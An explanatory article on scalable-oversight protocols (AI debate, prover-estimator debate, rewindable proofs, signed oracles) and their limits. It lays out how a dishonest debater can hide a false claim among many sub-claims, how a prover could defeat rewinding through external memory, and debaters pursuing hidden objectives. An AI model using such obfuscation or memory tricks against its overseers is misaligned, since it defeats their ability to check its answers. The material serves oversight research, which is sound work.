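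Debaters may also have goals other than winning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses debate with cross-examination and a stochastic oracle, and allows for a latent objective such as moving the verifier's beliefs towards a chosen target. Rewarding only the winner does not directly protect against this.

The truthful prover must also be capable enough to win. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. In the game protocol, an oracle that backs the right side but plays worse than its opponent can lose, and the verifier then accepts a false answer with no indication that it is wrong. Doubly-efficient debate requires less of the honest debater, which only has to run M, but it must still predict human judgments accurately at every step.

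UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists what else debate needs to train systems towards the right goal: good human input, guarantees that training explores enough strategies, and a solution to obfuscated arguments, in which even a truthful debater can't locate the error.

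## When the truthful system cannot find the flaw

An oracle in the formal sense correctly answers every question of the kind it is defined for, and the original debate proposal gives the debaters a similar advantage. In the debate about the number of primes, Bob wins because he always knows where Alice has miscounted. A real AI system has limited computing power, and it may correctly identify an argument as wrong without being able to find the error.

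Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem at OpenAI in 2019, in debates between people. Their rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater could win with an argument too big for either side to understand. A year later, in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano named the problem "obfuscated arguments" and reported that they had no fix for it. Irving and others had warned years earlier that debate could fail when perfect play takes too much computation. Barnes and Christiano newly found that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this situation deliberately, and they thought it was possible for every physics question they had studied.

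### One false claim among a thousand

Suppose N is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. A fast test shows that N is not prime, so both debaters know that it has a factor. No published method can find the factor in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false, because the smaller prime lies in one of the ranges.

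If Bob could always pick the right range, he could find the factor in about 100 rounds, so picking correctly is as hard as factoring N. If he guesses, the chance that all his picks so far are right is one in 1,000 after the first round and one in a million after the second.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same failure in the model with two oracles, where D represents what the AI systems can judge in one step. The recursive shortcut works only if Bob knows which of Alice's first 1,000 steps to dispute. But suppose D answers "I don't know" to every step's question. Alice can still answer yes or no each time, and if exactly one of her answers is wrong, neither debater knows which. To be sure of catching the error, Bob must have all 1,000 steps expanded, which takes a million steps instead of the shortcut's 2,000.

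Bob fails to find the error only because his computing power is limited. Barnes and Christiano estimate that limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces the power of debate from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a witness that a polynomial-time machine with coin tosses can check. The overseer can then trust only conclusions that the debaters could have verified in full. For those conclusions, the debaters can write out their whole arguments and let a model trained to imitate a human check every step, without a debate.

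### How to hide an error

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic, which works as follows in a slightly simplified form. To defend a claim P, Alice picks a statement B that neither debater can settle and that is as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims:

- B implies P.
- If B implies P, then P is true.

Together these claims prove P. If P is true, both are true. If P is false, exactly one of them is false: the first if B is true, the second if B is false. Even if Bob is certain that P is false, he can't tell which claim to dispute unless he knows whether B is true. Alice can defend each of her two claims in the same way, with a new statement for each. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and if P is false, exactly one of them is false.

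In an ordinary debate, the dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that supports the answer and that an honest debater might make. If the answer is wrong, the sub-claim should have about an even chance of being false. After many such choices, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

This is harmful mainly because true arguments can look the same as obfuscated ones. In both cases, one debater presents a long argument and says it is almost certainly sound, while the other says it contains an error somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct in an honest argument and almost always correct in an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments about physics for comparison. Each had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident in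 a claim to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring argument itself to fool a judge. An honest debater can explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof that the primality test works, so failing to find an error is evidence for the proof but not for the factoring argument. For the physics arguments, honest debaters had no such explanation. An expert who has solved many similar problems may sense that an argument takes the wrong approach but be unable to justify this to a layperson.

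### Planted solutions

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to test whether Alice could know what she claims. In the factoring example, he chooses two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy wrongly answers no, Bob reveals the factor and wins.

This requires Bob to create a question together with its answer, which he can't always do. For example, a hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. Bob can choose an input, compute the output and ask Alice for an input that produces it. But if the debate is about inputs whose output is all zeros, he would first have to find such an input himself, which nobody can do.

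A commenter also objected that the copy could answer "I don't know" about Bob's number. That would count against Alice only if Bob's question were about as hard as hers, and someone who replied conceded that nobody knew how to make this condition precise in a useful way.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims and decides which one to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely the sub-claims are to be true. Before the debate, all parties agree on a rule for combining the answers and on a number ρ, which limits how sensitive Alice's arguments may be to small errors.

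1. Alice answers the question with yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or right, and splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the sub-claims. The protocol draws one combination and applies the agreed rule, which gives 1 if the current claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Alice's reward is this result minus Bob's probability for the current claim if she said "too low", the reverse if she said "too high", and zero if she said "right".
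4. Alice picks a sub-claim. It becomes the current claim, with the probability that Bob's estimates imply for it, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. At the lowest level, Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or right. A person judges the claim, and the verdict takes the place of the draw in calculating her reward.

The game is zero-sum, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. Alice profits on average in step 3 only if Bob's new estimates conflict with his previous one in the direction she named.

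Suppose ρ is 4 and the debate splits the claim only once. The first reward is then 1/16, the stake in step 3 is 1/4, and the final stake is 1. Alice answers yes and supports this with 20 sub-claims that must all be true. One of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says the answer is certainly no and that exactly one of the 20 is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Alice earns nothing in step 1, because the draw is always no, and nothing in step 3, because Bob's estimates agree with each other.

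Bob's estimates give each sub-claim a 95% chance of being true. In the last step, if Alice picks one and says that 95% is too low, she gains 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says "too high". Bob has defeated the argument without finding its flaw. Alice would have earned 1/16 if she had given the right answer and both debaters had been truthful throughout.

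### What the guarantee requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can produce probabilities that she can't tell from the truth. If the debate has d rounds of splitting, her average reward against this Bob is at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus an error that more computation can make as small as desired. If she answers truthfully and has suitable arguments, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. Wrong answers therefore lower her average reward over many questions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that she loses any particular debate in which she lies.

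The result also depends on Alice committing to a strategy first and Bob then choosing his best response to it. Game theorists call a stable outcome of this kind a Stackelberg equilibrium. The order matters because Bob's program queries Alice's strategy. In training, developers could approximate this order by updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

The theorem's two conditions are that Alice knows the right answer to every sub-claim that could come up and that her arguments are stable. If each condition fails on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium of this kind. With ρ = 4 and d = 5 rounds, guaranteeing 95% accuracy allows each condition to fail on only about one question in 410,000.

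The proof constructs Bob by starting from uniform probabilities and correcting them whenever Alice could tell them from the truth. Nobody can carry out this procedure in practice because each correction requires the true answers, so the theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him. The bound on his size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and about 10^18 for 20, so each split must produce only a few sub-claims.

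Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. If she knew which of the 20 sub-claims was false and he didn't, she could pick it, say that 95% was too high and gain 0.95. Irving was asked about this in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) and said that the two debaters should be the same or similar models. He expected the protocol to fail if Alice were much stronger.

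### Stability

An agreed rule is ρ-stable for a set of sub-claims if small errors in the sub-claims can't have a much larger effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated.

The rule that all 20 sub-claims must be true is not stable for ρ = 4. Suppose they are all true, but Bob lies and says the conclusion is certainly false because one unknown sub-claim is false. His estimates agree with each other, as before, so Alice can gain only in the last step, where she earns 0.05 by pointing out that Bob gave a true sub-claim 95% instead of 100%. She would have earned 1/16, or 0.0625, if Bob had been truthful, so he benefits from lying. If each sub-claim rests on 20 further ones, Bob can spread his lie over 400 claims, and Alice earns only 0.0025 instead of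 1/64, or about 0.0156.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the protocol needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe. If Alice uses an unstable argument for a false conclusion, she still gains almost nothing on average against a suitable Bob. However, the protocol may fail to reward a true conclusion if the only known argument for it is unstable.

Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, praised the formal work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. An overseer could always avoid accepting false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was how to do this without also rejecting honest arguments, and according to Barnes, the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. The protocol makes the rejection automatic, so Alice has no reason to learn obfuscation,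 but it still rejects honest arguments that look obfuscated.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with one, three and eight billion weights to play the two roles in debates about reading comprehension, with stronger models as judges. Learning failed. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate from the three-billion-weight model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how gradient training works, but don't consider the failure a refutation of the theory. It is weak evidence against the theory because models that can't split a claim coherently don't meet the theorem's conditions. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator on the judges' labels rather than on the protocol's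 rewards, and did not test obfuscated arguments.

### Picking a sub-claim at random

In 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob measures how sensitive Alice's argument is, then picks one of her sub-claims at random. He doesn't estimate any probabilities. The sensitivity measure, fractional block sensitivity, comes from the study of how many bits of its input an algorithm must read.

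Alice states whether each sub-claim is true or false, and the agreed rule must give her conclusion. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims for which reversing all of Alice's values at once would reverse the conclusion. Now give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight,

ρ = min Σ tᵢ

where no weight is negative and the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The same letter is appropriate because the rule is ρ-stable for the true answers exactly when their fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

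For example, suppose a modelling assumption counts as justified if most of 99 papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 papers are correct and support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false. Every sensitive block therefore contains at least 17 of those 66 papers. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero meets the condition. The total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9, which is the smallest possible. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of picking a false claim is at least 17/66, or about 26%.

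The same reasoning works for any rule. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong values form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1, out of a total of ρ. So if Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, the chance that its value is wrong is at least 1/ρ.

1. Alice splits the current claim and states a value for each sub-claim. If the rule doesn't give the answer she is defending, she loses.
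2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity. If it is above the agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to the weights, and Alice must defend the value she gave it.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if her value matches the verdict.

If each of five rounds splits a claim into 99 this way, the lowest level has 99^5 claims, or about 9.5 billion. Bob's random path leads from a false conclusion to a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024. Catching a lie therefore takes on the order of 1,024 debates instead of 9.5 billion checks. Catching it with 99% probability takes at most about 4,700 debates.

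The cost rises steeply as the majority gets narrower.

| Papers out of 99 that Alice says support the claim | How many of these must be false if her conclusion is false | ρ | ρ^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 41 | 2.2 | 51 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 880 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 65,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 312 million |

Each debate ends with one human judgment, so the overseer may need thousands of judgments for a single question. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one, but Alice would have to write out all 9.5 billion claims, and Bob would have to find the error among them. A single debate with random choices also gives a weak training signal, since at this depth a dishonest debater may win 99.9% of the time.

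The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions, but the guarantee of Li and colleagues holds for each question. Honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so it doesn't matter which of them adapts to the other. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Bob has to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but not which of them are false. Alice must still be able to solve all the sub-claims in her own argument.

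### A limit for every such protocol

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better on the same argument. Their proof combines Bob and the judge into a single checker with access to every sub-claim at every level. The checker can exchange any messages with Alice and can choose each question to the human-judgment oracle based on the earlier answers. If ρ is at least 4 at every split, there are five levels, and the questions at the bottom are all different, a checker that is right 90% of the time needs about 820 human judgments.

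One split is enough to show the idea behind the proof. Suppose that in one case 66 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, and in a second case 17 of those 66, chosen at random, do not. The two cases call for different verdicts, but a checker that asks about one paper has at most a 26% chance of hitting one of the 17. If it misses them, it receives the same answer in both cases and gives the same verdict. Over several levels, the chances of a hit multiply.

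Li and colleagues therefore conclude that going further requires giving up the black-box assumption, as the proof that IP equals PSPACE does. They consider it implausible that anyone could apply that proof's methods to human judgment, because this would amount to reading the code that produces the judgment. They leave open whether relaxing the assumption only partly would be enough.

They also ask whether Bob's own abilities could help. In the lower bound, the checker learns whether the sub-claims are true only from human answers and from Alice, who may lie, but a real Bob can solve many of the same problems as Alice. Barnes similarly hopes for a protocol that can recognise when the debaters would know where an argument's error was, if it had one. In the primality test, the debaters can use their mathematical concepts to judge a proposed lemma quickly, but they don't know which range contains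 a factor.

### Which arguments are stable

Arguments that weigh many pieces of evidence can be stable, as in much of empirical science and law. If a computation's verdict stays the same despite errors in a fraction ε of its answers, its fractional block sensitivity is at most about 1/ε. Li and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement when people have to judge every step. If an argument depends on 99 human judgments all being right, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37%.

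A long proof is unstable because one wrong step can invalidate it. If 99 steps must all be correct, every step is a sensitive block by itself, so ρ is 99. Splitting the proof more gradually doesn't help. If Alice halves a 1,024-step proof ten times, ρ is only 2 in each round, but these multiply to 2^10 = 1,024, so the expected amount of work is the same as for checking random steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and using debate for the rest.

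The same applies to many claims an overseer of AI systems would like to check. "This program has a security flaw" needs only one example, so ρ is 1. "None of this program's 1,000 functions has a security flaw" has a ρ of 1,000 if Alice argues for it function by function. To make a stable argument for the second claim, she would need another kind of evidence, such as many overlapping tests that would still support the conclusion if a few were faulty.

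Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that enough independent evidence for each basic claim can turn an unstable argument into a stable one, using repeated majority votes, a method that goes back to John von Neumann. The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, although the method's safety depends on that independence. Twenty witnesses repeating the same false rumour would win the vote. Alice must also be able to evaluate the evidence. Irving points out that rewriting a problem as polynomials would always produce plenty of independent evidence, but Alice generally couldn't work out the values.

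It is unclear how often real questions have stable arguments. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the judge can't see the proof. Answering them takes a sense of which proofs are natural, and Pfau didn't know what independent evidence for that would look like. Barnes also suggests that some translation questions may have no stable argument. A model that learned to translate without paired examples may translate a sentence correctly but have no compact argument for its translation that a person could check.

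## Doing without a truthful system

Every form of debate needs a system that argues for the truth well enough to win. Without one, the overseer faces a single untrusted prover. For almost every oracle, such a prover can't establish everything in PSPACE, but an overseer may want less than that. If a computation uses a million human judgments, and the overseer could in principle collect them all, the prover would only have to spare the overseer most of that work.

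### Why every answer may need a check

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that no protocol lets a verifier check every computation with far fewer oracle questions than it would need to run the computation itself. The proof is for the random oracle model (ROM), in which the oracle's answers are all random. For every t, there is a computation of about t steps whose result no prover can establish unless the verifier asks the oracle a number of questions proportional to t.

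The example of odd and even counts shows why. If the verifier asks only 100 of 1,000 questions and we reverse one answer at random, its chance of asking the reversed question is at most 10%. A cheating prover can run the honest prover's program with the old answer to that question and send the same messages as before. A verifier that always accepts a true claim about the count therefore accepts the false one at least 90% of the time.

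The result of Barbara and colleagues also holds against provers with limited computing power, because the cheating prover does hardly more work than the honest one. This rules out a cryptographic fix. The result holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages and the verifier runs for much longer than the original computation. The limit does not apply to debate, because an opponent tells the verifier which question to ask.

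A second theorem concerns witnesses. Suppose the prover claims that some string of t bits passes t tests, each a question to the oracle about that string. The prover can send all t bits of the string. Barbara and colleagues show that no protocol lets it send substantially fewer, even if the verifier may ask many more than t questions. Much shorter messages can direct the verifier to only a tiny fraction of the 2^t possible strings.

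### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

The first proof relies on a computation whose result depends on every answer. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues showed that one untrusted prover is enough for ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. For example, if 600 of 1,000 people vote yes and the verdict requires more than half, 99 wrong answers can't change the verdict, so this computation is ε-robust for ε = 9.9%.

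If the prover claims a false output for an ε-robust computation, more than a fraction ε of the answers behind that claim must be wrong. A verifier who checks k of those answers at random misses all the wrong ones with probability below (1 − ε)^k. For ε = 1%, 459 checks bring that probability below 1%, regardless of how many queries the computation makes.

| ε | Checks for a risk below 1% | Checks for a risk below one in a million |
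|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13 | 39 |
| 10% | 44 | 132 |
| 1% | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 13,809 |

The saving in checks depends on the computation being long. Suppose the review of caffeine studies, with its 400 possible flaws, still reaches the right verdict when up to 1% of the judgments are wrong. A false verdict then requires at least five wrong judgments, and an overseer who never checks the same judgment twice must check 240 of the 400 to bring the risk of missing all the wrong ones below 1%. If the review can tolerate 10% wrong judgments, 44 checks are enough.

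### Fixing the answers in advance

The verifier can't simply ask the prover for 459 answers, because a prover that knew which answers the verifier would check could give those truthfully and lie about the rest. The prover must therefore commit to the full list of questions and answers before the verifier chooses. The verifier also needs to know that this list leads to the claimed output and that the questions on it are the ones that come up in the computation. Chen and colleagues arrange this with a hash, a short string calculated from a longer text.

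1. The prover runs the computation, lists all the questions and answers, and sends the verifier a hash of the list.
2. Using a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, the prover shows that it knows a list with this hash. It also shows that the computation, when it receives the answers on the list, asks the questions on the list and produces the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε positions at random. The prover reveals those entries, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

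The prover calculates the hash as a tree. It hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value is left. To reveal one entry out of a million, it sends the entry and about 20 hashes, from which the verifier can recalculate the top of the tree. To change an entry afterwards, the prover would have to find two texts with the same hash. For ε = 1%, the verifier makes 200 checks, which miss a decisive set of lies with probability below 14%, and repeating the protocol lowers that probability further.

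A prover with unlimited computing power could find two such texts, so Chen and colleagues also give a version without cryptography. It uses interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list and learns that the list is close to one that gives the claimed output. This guarantee would normally be too weak, but for an ε-robust computation, a list close to the true one gives the true output. The verifier's work in this version still grows with the length of the computation, but the number of questions to the oracle barely does.

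### Questions that depend on earlier answers

In many computations, later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose people first judge which of 10,000 company records look suspicious, then answer detailed questions about those records. To check a second-round entry, the verifier has to confirm that the computation would include that question, which depends on the first-round answers.

The version without cryptography handles this by working backwards. After the proof about the final output, the prover gives a second proof that the second-round questions follow from the first-round answers. But this step may not be robust, because changing one first-round answer may change many second-round questions. A cheating prover could keep several slightly different first-round lists, wait to learn which second-round entries the verifier will check, and then pick whichever list suits it.

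To prevent this, the prover sends a checksum of each round's list at the start. Chen and colleagues construct the checksum so that two different lists can't share it if both are close to the same list. At most one list near the correct one therefore fits, which leaves the prover no choice. The number of questions to the oracle grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The protocol with the hash doesn't need these checksums, because the hash fixes all the rounds at once.

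The definition of robustness also becomes more demanding. An answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the query the computation actually made. If one early false answer leads to different queries and all the later answers are true, the run contains a single wrong answer, and an ε-robust computation must still reach the same output. For example, a plan in which people choose between two methods and then rely entirely on the chosen one is robust only if both methods would give the same result.

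### Oracles with algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues' second route allows any computation but requires the oracle to be a polynomial of low degree over a large finite field. The verifier must be able to query the oracle at any number in that field, including numbers that don't stand for a real question. The verifier then needs only one query.

Suppose the oracle's answer to z is z² + 1, with all arithmetic modulo 101, and the computation queries the oracle on 3 and then on 5. The right answers are 10 and 26. The prover commits to two polynomials, G(i) = 2i + 1, which gives the i-th question, and F(i) = 4i² + 4i + 2, which should give its answer. To pass off 27 as the second answer, the prover needs a different F, such as 4i² + 5i + 1, which gives 10 and 27. The verifier picks a random number, say 7, and asks for the values of both polynomials there. The prover has to send G(7) = 15 and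 F(7) = 30, but the oracle's answer to 15 is 24. The false F agrees with the right one only at i = 1, so the verifier detects the lie for 100 of the 101 numbers it could pick.

The proof of the impossibility theorem reverses one answer, which is not possible here because two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere. For a computation with a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, a false F agrees with the right one at no more than about 100 million points, so the chance of picking one of them from a field with 2^128 elements is negligible. The commitment relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Barbara and colleagues leave open whether low-degree oracles allow a protocol secure against provers with unlimited computing power.

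Chen and colleagues suggest using this for databases such as the web, because a standard construction turns any database into a polynomial of this kind. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the overseer trusts would have to process the whole database to answer that one question. The method doesn't work for human judgment, because people can't judge a study whose features take the value 17. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple kind of machine learning model could learn.

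### Restoring the prover to a saved state

In most uses of cryptography, the prover runs on someone else's computer. But an overseer who runs an AI system can save its state, ask it a question, and restore the saved state, which erases the exchange from its memory. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this rewinding in place of a hash and call the resulting protocols rewindable interactive proofs.

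Suppose the prover has worked out a list of a million answers, and the verifier wants to see entries 17 and 403,112. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks for entry 17, restores the state, and asks for entry 403,112. The second reply is the same as it would have been if the verifier had never asked for entry 17. Each reply therefore depends only on the saved state and the position requested, so the replies behave like a list that the prover wrote down before it heard any questions.

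The protocol for an ε-robust computation works as follows.

1. The prover runs the computation and records every intermediate value, including the oracle's answers. It then encodes the record with an error-correcting code, so that any two different records differ in many places, and keeps the result instead of sending it.
2. The verifier reads a few symbols to check that the encoded record is close to that of a valid computation with the claimed output. It restores the prover before reading each symbol.
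3. The verifier picks about 1.8/ε of the oracle questions at random, which is 180 for ε = 1%. It recovers each question and its recorded answer from the encoded record, and asks the oracle the same question.

Guan and colleagues prove that an honest prover always succeeds and that a cheating prover, even with unlimited computing power, succeeds with probability at most 1/3. Running the protocol 26 times, each time from the initial state, reduces this probability to less than one in a trillion. The verifier has to process the description of the computation once, but can reuse this work for any number of inputs. Its running time for each input then depends on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, and hardly at all on the length of the computation. The prover's work is proportional to the length of the computation. The theorem assumes that each question to the oracle is very short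 compared with the computation.

Earlier protocols got a similar effect by questioning several provers that can't communicate with each other. Any such protocol also works with one rewindable prover, with the same risk of error. Converting a protocol for one rewindable prover into one for two separate provers makes a cheater much more likely to succeed.

The guarantee fails if the prover has any memory that the verifier doesn't restore, and Guan and colleagues name external storage as the case where this happens. The model could use a file it can write to, or another running system it can message, to keep track of which entries the verifier has already requested. The saved state must also include the source of the model's random choices. These conditions are realistic for a model that runs in isolation on the overseer's hardware, but an agent with internet access doesn't meet them.

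### The experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested these requirements on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a classifier that receives only six of an image's nonzero pixels and identifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Each computation queried it on many random sets of six pixels from one image and accepted a proposed digit if more than half of the answers supported it. The number of queries ranged from 2^8 (256) to 2^26 (about 67 million).

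The verifier needed a median of about 76 questions to the oracle, and this hardly changed with the size of the computation. At the largest size, it asked one question for every 840,000 that the computation used. A cheating prover's chance of success was below one in a trillion. So few questions were enough because the votes had wide margins, with a median ε of about 0.31.

The verifier was slower than running the computation directly until the number of questions reached about seven million. At the largest size, it took about an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. Guan and colleagues note that this comparison disadvantages their protocol, because they had computed the classifier's answers in advance and looked them up in a table. If every answer required running a large model or asking a person, the saving in questions would matter much more than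 the extra arithmetic.

In a second experiment, replacing hashes with rewinding in an existing proof system for an ordinary computation without an oracle made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. Part of the gain came from a lower security requirement. A prover that uses hashes can retry in private until it finds a lucky combination, whereas a rewindable prover gets one attempt, which the verifier observes.

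The provers in both experiments were conventional programs, so the results measure the resources the protocol requires but don't show that anyone can apply it to a language model. Guan and colleagues also chose the 50 images because they had clear votes at the smallest size, and they concede that this task doesn't need a prover. A verifier could estimate a majority vote by sampling about 76 of the answers itself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and their test computations did neither.

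### Signed answers

Sometimes the overseer must not see the evidence. For example, an employer may need to know that a worker is fit to work at heights without reading the worker's medical records. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that no protocol can keep such evidence secret for all computations with an oracle, even if the verifier may run for longer than the computation. To check that an answer about the records is genuine, the verifier has to ask the oracle the question, which may contain the records. The same limit applies to debate.

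Their solution is an oracle that digitally signs each question and answer, as a physician might sign a judgment. The prover collects the signed answers and proves, without revealing them, that they support the conclusion. The verifier only has to check this proof and never queries the oracle. As Chiesa and colleagues note, the method needs neither a truthful opponent nor a robust computation, so it also offers a new approach to oversight when nothing is secret. However, the overseer has to trust the signer. The method saves the verifier time but doesn't reduce the number of human judgments, because the prover needs a real signature for each of the 400 possible flaws and can't use a prediction instead.

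### Cryptographic assumptions after the AI results of 2026

The protocols that use hashes, lattices or signatures are secure only if certain problems are too hard for the prover. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released preprints with AI-discovered arguments against a well-known assumption of this kind, the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be made true grows exponentially with the number of variables, even for formulas of a simple type. Assuming these results are correct, researchers derived a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, on which many digital signatures depend. Guan and colleagues mention this work and doubt that it is prudent for oversight to rely on such assumptions.

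This work doesn't rule out secure hash functions, and a subexponential algorithm can still be far too slow to use. But the main evidence for a cryptographic assumption is that many capable people have failed to break it, and in oversight the prover may be more capable than all of them. It may even belong to the same family of systems that produced the new results. The rewinding protocol and the version based on proofs of proximity avoid this weakness because they are secure whatever the prover can compute.

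### Which oversight tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when the oracle is human judgment. People make mistakes, so a verdict that a few mistakes could reverse doesn't mean much. But many important tasks are not robust, including the example that opens their paper, in which a language model writes a long legal contract and every passage has to be correct. If one passage in 1,000 is harmful, 459 random checks find it less than half the time. Guan and colleagues' example is a model that reads hundreds of pages of records to determine which laws a company has broken. A single page can prove a violation, so one false judgment may be enough to produce a false report that there was none.

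Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority. This guards against accidental errors but doesn't reduce the number of judgments. Suppose the verdict on the caffeine studies depends on each of the 400 judgments, and 21 people make each one. A liar then has to falsify only 11 of the 8,400 answers to reverse one majority. To have a 99% chance of catching this, the overseer would have to check about 2,870 answers, seven times as many as the original review needed. If the 400 judgments are unrelated, the impossibility theorem rules out any cleverer kind of redundancy.

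Tasks that add up a large amount of evidence, such as estimating how often a model gives harmful advice across a million conversations, are better candidates. These tasks also have low fractional block sensitivity, so they suit debates with random choices. Many are simple enough that the overseer could sample the evidence without a prover. The protocols are most useful for tasks in between, where the computation is too complicated for plain sampling but no small group of answers determines the result.

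The overseer must also know ε, which can depend on the answers it is trying to avoid collecting. A vote of 90% to 10% is robust, but if the true vote is 50.1% to 49.9%, a prover can reverse the result by falsifying about one answer in 1,000. An overseer who assumed that ε was 1% would then make too few checks without knowing it. One remedy is to require the prover to show a stronger claim, such as that at least 60% of the votes were yes. To show this for a proposal that got at most 50%, the prover would have to falsify at least a tenth of the votes. The overseer would then have to leave close cases undecided.

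Guan and colleagues computed ε exactly for their digit experiment, but this required all of the classifier's answers. They state that the experiment doesn't show that more complex computations, or even arbitrary MNIST images, are robust enough. Their implementation doesn't yet achieve the verifier's running time given in the theorem, and their analysis doesn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover. With a real model, the verifier would have to copy the model's state before every question.

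## What experiments with weak judges show

The theorems about provers and debates concern ideal players. Experiments with people and language models can test whether weaker versions of the same claims hold in practice. Four predictions are measurable:

- A weak judge is right more often when it can consult a stronger system.
- Two systems that argue for opposite answers help the judge more than a single adviser does.
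- The judge gains more when the systems are further ahead of it.
- Asking the same source again doesn't remove the errors that it makes every time.

In a typical experiment, the researchers know the right answers and the judge doesn't. They compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy after hearing a single adviser, which they call consultancy, or with no help.

### Missing information and missing skill

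A system can have an advantage over the judge because it has seen something the judge hasn't, or because it reasons better. The first experiments studied missing information. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a six-pixel classifier like the one in the rewinding experiment, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters who could see the whole image each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%.

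Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models in 2024. The questions were about long texts that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate, and AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. A single adviser also helped, but less. The debaters could quote the text, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine, so a quotation worked much like a witness.

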